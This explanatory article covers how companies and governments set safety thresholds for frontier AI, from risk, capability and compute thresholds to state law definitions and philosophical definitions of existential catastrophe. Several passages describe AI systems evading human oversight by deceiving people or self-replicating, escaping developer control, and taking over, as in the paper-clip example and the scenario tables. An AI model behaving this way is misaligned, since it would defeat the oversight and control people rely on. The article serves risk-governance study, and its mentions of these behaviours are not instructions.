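# Setting safety thresholds for powerful AI when the catastrophic risk is imprecisely defined

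## The question of how much AI risk is too much

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a model's developer must add safety measures or stop. Companies and governments write such thresholds mostly for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. They are concerned about harms ranging from a crippling cyberattack or a terrorist's biological weapon to the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. People disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe, how likely one is, and how much risk is acceptable. Companies and governments set limits despite these disagreements, but whether they can set them well, and whether they should settle the definitions first, are open questions.

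In practice, the question becomes most pressing when a developer decides whether to start a large training run or release a finished model. Going ahead with either exposes people who had no say in the decision to the risks the model creates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company making such a decision necessarily accepts some level of risk. Their example is a release that raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. The company accepts the added risk, whatever its size, even if it never estimated it or wrote it down.

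An extra risk of 0.01% per release, or one chance in 10,000, might seem acceptable to a careful firm, but it adds up across the industry. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each make five such releases a year and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of the fifty releases leads to a weapon is then 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5% (one in 200) a year. No company chose that total, and nobody asked the people who bear the risk whether they accept it. Koessler and colleagues found that, as of June 2024, frontier companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

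### Kinds of threshold

Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A 1-in-10 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1 million deaths both have an expected toll of 100 deaths, though few people would treat them alike.

A threshold turns a measured or estimated quantity into a duty to act. For example, a company might decide not to release any model that scores above a set mark on a hacking test until the company has improved its security. It is important to choose the mark in advance, because a firm that waits for the test result will be tempted to set the mark above its model's score.

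A risk threshold states a likelihood and a severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying a hundred million hours a year would have one such failure every ten years on average. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a rule of the same form, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They don't give values for X and Y, and choosing those values is the hard part of setting the threshold.

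A capability threshold uses what a model can do as a proxy for risk. Google, for instance, watches for models that help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

A training-compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on their providers. The language-model developer Cohere objected in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Koessler and colleagues also call compute a very imperfect proxy, and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

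A red line marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable, however good the developer's safeguards are. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would draw such a line by permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

Developers can easily measure compute and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor indicator of harm. Capabilities are a better indicator but take more work to test. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

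People also use the terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) had to supply a glossary before putting 98 statements to 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They note that some practitioners use "capability threshold" for a capability together with the safeguards it calls for, while others could take it to mean the capability alone. "Red line" has no universally accepted meaning either.

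### The Seoul promises

Thresholds became a matter of international agreement at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models and when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,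 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

The commitments were voluntary. Signatories could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people would use the model or other relevant factors, and could set them at any level. The phrase "deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides. According to the UK government, the companies would decide, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that researches model safety, was glad that the parties had agreed to set out "red lines", meaning points at which development becomes unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation.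 By the definitions above, these are capability or risk thresholds, because a developer with adequate safeguards could continue.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They named two kinds of dangerous capability: giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or self-replicating without permission. China took part in the talks but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New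 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the two documents divided the work between companies, which would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models, and countries, which would work out where risks become severe. The severity of a risk depends mostly on what a model could do and what people could do with it, while deciding whether a severe risk is tolerable means considering who bears it, who gains from it and who has the standing to agree to it. By Donelan's description, companies would decide what is tolerable, at least at first. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that decision. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed later that year generally wanted several parties to set thresholds, rather than companies or governments alone.

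By late 2026 the question had become urgent. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that his government's AI Security Institute believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the US Congress to legislate safeguards and said his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence (*People must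 remain in control of the future*, 2026).

### The argument for setting limits anyway

The case for acting before the definitions are in order has five steps:

1. The harm from advanced AI may be vast.
2. Its definition and its probability are both imprecise.
3. Imprecision alone does not show that a risk is negligible.
4. Doing nothing also accepts a level of risk.
5. So a society should set limits with the means it has, and revise them as it learns.

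The last step is the conclusion, and it follows from the other four only if we also assume that a limit set by rough methods is likely to do more good than harm. Critics dispute every step, but most of the practical disagreement is about this assumption.

Some experts in the field estimate a high chance of catastrophe. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The journalist Franzen (2026) reports Hubinger's figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but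 is more worried about some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), written for Breakthrough Journal by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, takes a similar line. It calls the extinction scenarios far-fetched but accepts that people could do terrible damage with AI. It criticises a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, for ruling out nuclear war as a route to extinction because the world has too few warheads, even though such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. It therefore leaves much of premise 1 unchallenged but rejects extinction as the yardstick (what "existential catastrophe" covers is itself in dispute).

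Hardly anyone claims that the probability in premise 2 is precise, but people disagree about what kind of imprecision it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI is not a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. If he is right, one should estimate the probability under each policy instead of looking for a single number. Christiano's coin flip is already an estimate of this kind, since it assumes reckless building. He thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high under realistic policy responses.

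Anyone can make the definition of the harm exact by picking a number. A confidential Anthropic proposal for Congress would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds specify which harms count under the proposal, but leave open whether 50 is the right number and how likely the harm must be before the block applies.

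Premise 3 removes one reason for ignoring a risk but gives no reason for taking it seriously. The Breakthrough Journal writers want anyone who predicts catastrophe to lay out the pathway to it, along with the assumptions and mathematics behind the estimate. Such a critic could grant premise 3 as worded and still give a scenario little weight, arguing that nobody has shown how it would happen. The remaining dispute would be over who has to provide the pathway and how detailed it must be.

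Premise 4 applies to preventing a release as well as to permitting one, since either choice accepts a risk. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly for this reason. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are great. Someone who gives these considerations enough weight can agree that inaction is a choice but deny that this favours strict limits.

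The conclusion has critics who agree on little else. President Donald Trump posted in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Casar thinks slowing development is not enough and wants an outright ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), doubts Amodei's premise that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If they can't, a threshold that lets a developer proceed once it has taken enough care makes proceeding seem safer than it is.

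Others doubt that thresholds are a sound method, though they may share the worry about AI. Some experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues questioned whether thresholds suit advanced AI at all, because the relevant quantities are so hard to measure. It is unclear how many of the 166 would say so, because the questionnaire never asked them directly. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implicitly suggested that thresholds are desirable.

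## What is imprecise about catastrophic and existential risk

Setting thresholds for catastrophic or existential risk is difficult even before measurement begins, because people often mean different things by these terms and so disagree about what to measure.

Catastrophic and existential risk can be imprecise in four ways. The boundary may be blurred, as when a definition requires the loss of "most" of humanity's future and leaves open whether 60% is enough. One term may cover several concepts. Some writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction, others include anything comparably bad, and others use it loosely for any global disaster. The definition may contain a disputed value judgement, such as whether a world of contented machines without humans would be a loss. Finally, the causal pathway may be unclear, so that nobody can say which events belong to the catastrophe or when it happened.

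These kinds of imprecision are different from uncertainty about probability. Someone who knew the exact probability of every possible future would still have to decide which ones to call catastrophes. More evidence can narrow a probability without settling whether losing 60% of a good future is enough to count as a catastrophe. Conversely, "more than 50 deaths in one attack" is a precise definition, even though the chance of such an attack may be very uncertain.

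Loose wording can confuse a risk with the catastrophe itself. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, gives the example of a paper on pandemics that assumed a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this is a chance of causing a chance of catastrophe, but the intended meaning was presumably a chance of causing the catastrophe.

### From extinction to lost value

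In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tests a series of definitions, revising or rejecting each one. She starts with the extinction of the human species. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also wouldn't be a disaster in itself if our descendants evolved into another species, or if they settled other planets and left the Earth empty. The revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

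This version is fairly precise, but it leaves out too much. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level for good. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. People survive in all these cases, yet the loss could be about as large as if humanity went extinct. Greaves therefore keeps extinction as a benchmark and looks for a definition that covers any event roughly as bad or worse.

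Her next candidate defines an existential catastrophe as an event that actually brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, judged with hindsight. On this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies. A world dictatorship that looks permanent but falls after ten years was probably never an existential catastrophe. More strangely, trivial acts can qualify. Helping somebody across the road would be an existential catastrophe if the slight delay changed which people were later born and one of them founded a permanent tyranny a century later.

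Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude the road-crossing case, but it would also exclude extinction, since most of what extinction destroys lies in the centuries that would have followed. Greaves does not think the road-crossing case refutes the hindsight definition, which she still regards as a reasonable alternative. She prefers to count the loss of expected value, meaning the probability-weighted average value of all possible futures. Helping someone across the road does not change that average, because nobody has reason to think the act more likely to lead to tyranny than to prevent it.

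She bases expected value on the probabilities that the available evidence supports, which creates a puzzle. In her example of a secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and most people hope to overthrow it, but only the inner circle knows that its AI technology has made its rule permanent. If the public found out, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply. On a simple reading, the discovery would then be an existential catastrophe, even though the takeover had already done the damage. Her remedy is to ask what an event would change while holding fixed whatever it does not cause, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging. By this test, the discovery does not make the future worse, because it only reveals harm that the takeover caused.

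She also considers objective chances, which exist whether or not anyone has evidence of them. President Kennedy apparently had something like this in mind when he put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. But different sciences describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which level the chances should come from.

A last repair deals with duration. Imagine a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could match that of extinction, but Greaves finds the case unrealistic and sees a reason to restrict the term to permanent losses. Her preferred definition is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Leaving permanence aside, the test is:

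E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

V is the value of the future, C is the event in question, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. The left side is the loss in value from the event, and the bracket is the loss in value from extinction.

### How much has to be lost

Greaves suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable. The choice matters a good deal, though not in every case. One of her examples is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. With invented values, extinction might be worth 0, the future before the takeover 100, and a dictatorship that never falls 5. If an overthrow restores the full 100, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. That is a 94% loss, so the takeover counts at either value of α.

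If the chance of overthrow rises to 20%, the expected value becomes 24 and the loss 76%, which is an existential catastrophe at the 50% mark but not at the 90% mark. The dictatorship stops counting as one at a 5% chance of overthrow under the 90% mark, and at a 47% chance under the 50% mark. Uncertainty about probability therefore also affects the classification, since two people with the same values and the same α may classify the same takeover differently because they disagree about the chance of overthrow.

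Most writers on the subject speak of lost potential rather than lost expected value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, applied it to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". About a decade later he reworded the threat as either premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* uses a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

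Ord deliberately doesn't specify how much of humanity's potential must be lost for an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying "I leave the thresholds vague", though he adds that the greater part of our potential must be gone, with very little remaining. He counts a permanent collapse even if some minor kinds of flourishing survive or there is a remote chance of recovery. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" of humanity's potential to the definition, so that nobody thinks the destruction must be complete. This would rule out a reading Ord never intended, but leave the threshold almost as vague. Greaves thinks some vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague and a precise figure would misrepresent it.

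She is less happy with the word "potential". If it means the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would leave humanity's potential intact. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition assumes away the failures that worry people, including dictatorship. She concludes that the word works only when it means expected value, and that saying "expected value" would be clearer.

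### Values inside the definition

Bostrom's "desirable" and Greaves's "value" are openly evaluative terms, so people who disagree about what is valuable will apply them differently. The researchers Cremer and Kemp argue that definitions like these also carry hidden values. Even using extinction as a yardstick depends on a disputed judgement. Premature extinction is an enormous loss if we add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but if what matters is how things go for particular people, it is less clear that preventing future people from existing harms anyone. Some philosophers give so much weight to suffering that, on their view, extinction might not be bad. Others think an early end to humanity would be an improvement because of the harm humans do to animals.

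These objections affect the formula directly, because if the future is on balance worse than extinction, the bracket on the right becomes negative. Extinction then fails the test and an event that changes nothing passes it, which is the wrong way round. Greaves acknowledges that her approach picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and says that people who reject that premise need another benchmark. They may well still want the term, since they too can regard a permanent tyranny as a disaster on this scale.

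It is also unclear who counts as "humanity". Ord includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to, and Bostrom does not think it would necessarily be a catastrophe if our species changed itself beyond recognition, as Convergence Analysis explains in a companion post. By their definitions, AI systems replacing humans could be acceptable or could end everything worthwhile. Ord's examples of existential catastrophe include a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. Greaves adds that even a takeover by unfeeling AI need not qualify if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Many people would still call that a catastrophe because everyone they know would be dead.

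Ord's definition also covers cases where nobody suffers. If humanity could achieve far more than it has, then irrevocably giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nothing looks wrong at first, but they may have ruined the child's prospects. Someone content with the present state of civilisation would not consider giving up further progress a catastrophe, and evidence about AI would not resolve the disagreement.

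### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The definitions so far describe what humanity loses but not how. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) separates two causal pathways. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. People could interfere with production, and their bodies contain atoms the AI could use.

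Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to cope until some shock sets off a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2035, AI-made fakes have destroyed trust in the media, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into critical networks, governments watch everyone, and opaque financial products have weakened the markets. None of these problems would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents, markets crash, and governments can't restore order because nobody believes them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may be irreversible.

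The boundaries of this second pathway are much harder to define. When the paper-clip machine takes over, people can at least identify the event and the system responsible. In the 2035 story, the cyberattack is the obvious cause of the collapse, but a healthier society might have recovered from it. Removing any one of the earlier harms might not have prevented the collapse either. So it is unclear which developer's model contributed enough to count, or when a limit should have stopped it. Kasirzadeh writes of risks crossing "critical thresholds" but leaves their values to other work.

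One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker one to think it would be permanent, since most societies recovered from the pandemic's disruption. Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to track or predict. She considers the complexity an advantage because analysts then have to look at how harms interact, and she proposes computer simulations to refine the hypothesis. This defends the model as a way of thinking about AI, but it doesn't provide the boundary needed to write a threshold.

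The contrast with earlier writers is less sharp than it first appears, because a decisive moment could pass without anyone noticing. Ord describes existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment, which is why Kasirzadeh quotes him. But Convergence Analysis points out that Ord dates a slow catastrophe such as climate change to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. It also cites Christiano's account of AI failure, in which there may be no discrete moment when people generally recognise the failure.

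### Counting deaths and dollars

Legislators have avoided most of these problems by choosing numbers. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

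In that incident the model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

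The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same numbers, list and exclusions, as does the New York State Senate (2026) bill that replaced the text of New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm alert, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. An earlier version of New York's bill used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. An incident that killed 60 people and did little other damage would fall below that threshold but above the current one.

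Figures set in law get reused elsewhere. The Anthropic proposal for Congress that TechSpot reported uses the same pair. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center also used them to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they did so because certain frontier AI laws use these figures. Using the same figures makes results easier to compare, but it adds no independent support for choosing 50. California's law requires a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model, but does not require one for the definition of catastrophic risk.

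The numbers make part of the boundary exact, but "foreseeable", "material" and "materially contribute" require judgement. The conditions also exclude some harms that the numbers alone would include. If a model's bad medical advice killed thousands of patients one at a time, the deaths would not count, because they would not come from a single incident and bad advice is not on the list. An attack on a power grid would also seem to fall outside the definition if a hacker directed the model step by step, because a human was overseeing the attack. An unsupervised model's theft of just over $1 billion would qualify, even if nobody was hurt.

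A 2026 expert study sets a far higher threshold than the state laws, at one million deaths or $100 billion. Its death count is 20,000 times theirs, but its dollar figure is only 100 times theirs. One death or serious injury corresponds to $20 million of damage in the state laws, while one death corresponds to $100,000 in the study. These ratios need not be judgements about what a life is worth, but they affect which events count. The study's threshold excludes a chemical attack that kills 5,000 people, unless it also costs $100 billion, and includes a financial disaster of that size that kills no one. Neither definition distinguishes between a recoverable disaster and the end of humanity once an outcome passes the threshold.

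### Five outcomes, four definitions

To compare the definitions, take five outcomes in which AI plays a part:

1. An AI system escapes its developer's control and kills everyone.
2. An unsupervised AI cyberattack destroys the world's power grids, most people die, and industrial civilisation never returns.
3. A regime uses AI to take permanent control of the world with almost no violence or destruction, and most people live badly from then on.
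4. A terrorist with expert-level help from a model releases a pathogen that kills 50 million people, and the world recovers.
5. Over several decades, people hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, without mass death or great material damage.

The table applies only the figures of the million-death line, and assumes for the last column that a large fraction means at least half.

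| Outcome | State laws: over 50 people or $1 billion | One million deaths or $100 billion | Premature extinction | Permanent loss of expected value (Greaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the future would have been good |
| Collapse without recovery | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent world dictatorship | No | No | No | Yes, if life is bad enough and escape unlikely |
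| Pandemic killing 50 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradual loss of control | No | No | No | Depends on what the AI systems do |

Only extinction meets all four definitions, and it meets the one in the last column only under an assumption about the future. The pandemic is not really a borderline case, because both definitions of catastrophic harm include it and both definitions of existential catastrophe exclude it. It would kill about 0.6% of the people now alive and be one of the worst events in history, but humanity would still have its future. People who disagree about whether to call it existential are probably using the word for different concepts.

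Collapse and dictatorship are borderline cases of existential catastrophe mainly because some people still use the term for extinction alone. If they adopted the broader concept that Greaves, Bostrom and Ord all recommend, the collapse would clearly count. Whether the dictatorship counted would still depend on the chance of overthrow and the choice of α.

The dictatorship also shows that an existential catastrophe can fall outside the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk. A bloodless and permanent takeover could deprive humanity of most of its future without killing 51 people or destroying $1 billion of property, so a developer could rule out every catastrophic risk in the legal sense and leave this one unaddressed. The common assumption that existential catastrophes are the most extreme catastrophic ones holds for the loose definition of global catastrophic risk that Convergence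 Analysis takes from Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković, which covers serious damage to human well-being worldwide.

Gradual loss of control is the hardest of the five to classify. The numerical definitions don't cover it because they require casualties or damage, and the state laws also require a single incident. Under the broader concept, whether it counts depends on how much control people have lost, whether they could ever regain it, and whether the AI systems go on to create a good world. People who value human self-government in itself may call the outcome a catastrophe even if everyone is comfortable, while those who count only welfare may not.

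## When an imprecisely defined risk still justifies action

People who disagree about whether a bloodless world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe can still agree to spend money on preventing such a dictatorship. To do so, they need some idea of how bad it would be, how likely it is and how much prevention would cost. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

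Anyone judging an uncertain danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. If one of these mistakes does far more harm than the other, it makes sense to accept more of the less harmful mistakes to avoid the worse one. Missing a threat to the whole species does far more harm than a false alarm, so the people who want to dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof.

The third step is weaker than it looks because the harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond. Studying a danger that turns out to be imaginary does little harm, but shutting down a useful technology because of one could do a great deal.

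### Unequal costs of error

For the second step, Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, whose *Rejecting the ideal of value-free science* (2007) compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Emergency doctors treat many patients for possible heart attacks even though some turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack can be fatal. Courts let some guilty defendants go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. A doctor and a juror who are equally unsure can therefore be right to act differently.

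Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, explains that reducing false alarms means missing more dangers unless researchers devise a better test. One of her examples is dioxin, a toxic chemical that regulators assessed using a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats different doses and examined their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the liver slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide healthy makes dioxin look safer and leads to weaker rules, while calling it cancerous may burden industry needlessly. Governments were using the results to set limits while scientists still disagreed about what counted as liver cancer in rats.

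Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they classify such slides. MacGillivray (2019, *Risk Analysis*) disagrees. He wants risk assessors to aim only at describing the world correctly, and would bring in values later, as an explicit part of the decision. Applied to AI, his approach prevents people from counting the stakes twice. If a forecaster raises her estimate of extinction because missing a real danger would be terrible, and a minister then demands extra caution for the same reason, the policy will be stricter than either of them intended. Price's argument also holds under MacGillivray's approach, because it requires only that high stakes lower the probability at which people act, not that anyone think the danger more likely.

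The last step shifts the burden of proof. In a criminal trial it falls on the prosecution, because a wrongful conviction does so much harm. Price thinks that with AI it falls on those who dismiss the risk, and he would be sceptical of them even if they were experts. He acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a court, with rules about who must prove what and a judge to apply them, and wants scientific journals, national academies and other influential bodies to take on the responsibility in the meantime.

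### Challenger and the aviation ceiling

Price's main example of a missed danger is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected to a delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

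In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. (Price describes the managers' figure as a target, but Feynman reports it as their estimate.) At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate for mature rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

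NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one, but that record was too short to establish the risk. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss. The seals provided better evidence. They had eroded on earlier flights, in one case by a third of the depth at which they would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

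*Challenger* shows that people with a schedule to keep can badly misjudge a risk and mistake past luck for safety. It is weaker evidence that people should generally heed warnings, because Price chose a case that ended in disaster, and warnings that proved false rarely become famous. Price also notes that the engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas AI researchers have a much less direct link to a future, more general AI.

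He uses commercial aviation to estimate an acceptable level of risk. With approximately 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It has to be an upper bound because extinction would kill far more people than a plane crash. If a serious accident kills 200 people, the expected toll is 0.00002 deaths per flight, while a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths.

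Price doesn't say whether his ceiling applies to a single model, a year or the whole development of AI. If it applied to each release, the fifty releases a year in the earlier example would bring the annual risk to 1 in 200,000. The aviation figure comes from counting accidents over tens of millions of flights, but nobody can estimate the risk of extinction that way.

### A break-even rule

A low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't tell anyone how much to spend on it. Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, so that the expected loss is p × L. A measure that removes a fraction r of the risk saves p × r × L on average. If the measure costs C, it is worth taking when:

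p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C / (r × L), above which the measure pays for itself.

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk, and each life is valued, purely for illustration, at $1 million. If the harm is one million deaths, the loss is $1 trillion, and a tenth of that is $100 billion, so the measure is worth taking if the harm is at least 10% likely. If the harm is the death of all eight billion people, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 80,000. Valuing each life at $10 million would make both probabilities ten times lower.

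| Cost of removing a tenth of the risk | Break-even probability: one million deaths | Break-even probability: eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | 1 in 8 million |
| $10 billion | 10% | 1 in 80,000 |
| $1 trillion | Never worth it | 1 in 800 |

The table supports Price's principle, since the probability needed to justify action falls as the harm grows. But it also shows that a risk that his ceiling marks as too high to ignore can still be too low to justify a particular response. With a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction, removing a tenth of the risk is worth $80 million, which would pay for a good deal of research but not for the $10 billion measure.

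The rule treats a certain cost of $10 billion as equal to a tiny chance of losing vastly more, although many people would pay extra to avoid a loss that nobody could recover from. It also assumes that the measure creates no new dangers and that the money has no better use.

### When imprecision changes the decision

The rule can test whether an imprecise definition or probability is a reason to wait. Decision-makers apply it to every reasonable definition of the harm and every reasonable probability. If it always leads to the same decision, they can act without resolving the imprecision. Otherwise, they have to narrow the range of definitions or probabilities before the rule can guide them.

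Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10–20% within three decades, but three of the five experts consulted for the article said that AI poses no existential risk. It is also unclear whether anyone can estimate such a probability reliably. However, the $10 billion measure in the example is justified at 20%, 1% or 0.01%, so Hinton and a moderate sceptic could both support it.

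To reject action, a firm sceptic would have to put the chance of extinction below 1 in 80,000, which takes a lot of confidence. Suppose she thinks AI poses no such risk, but allows a 1% chance that her reasoning is wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is. Her overall probability is then 1 in 10,000, eight times the break-even level. Price has this calculation in mind when he asks whether people who dismiss the risk have considered that they might be mistaken.

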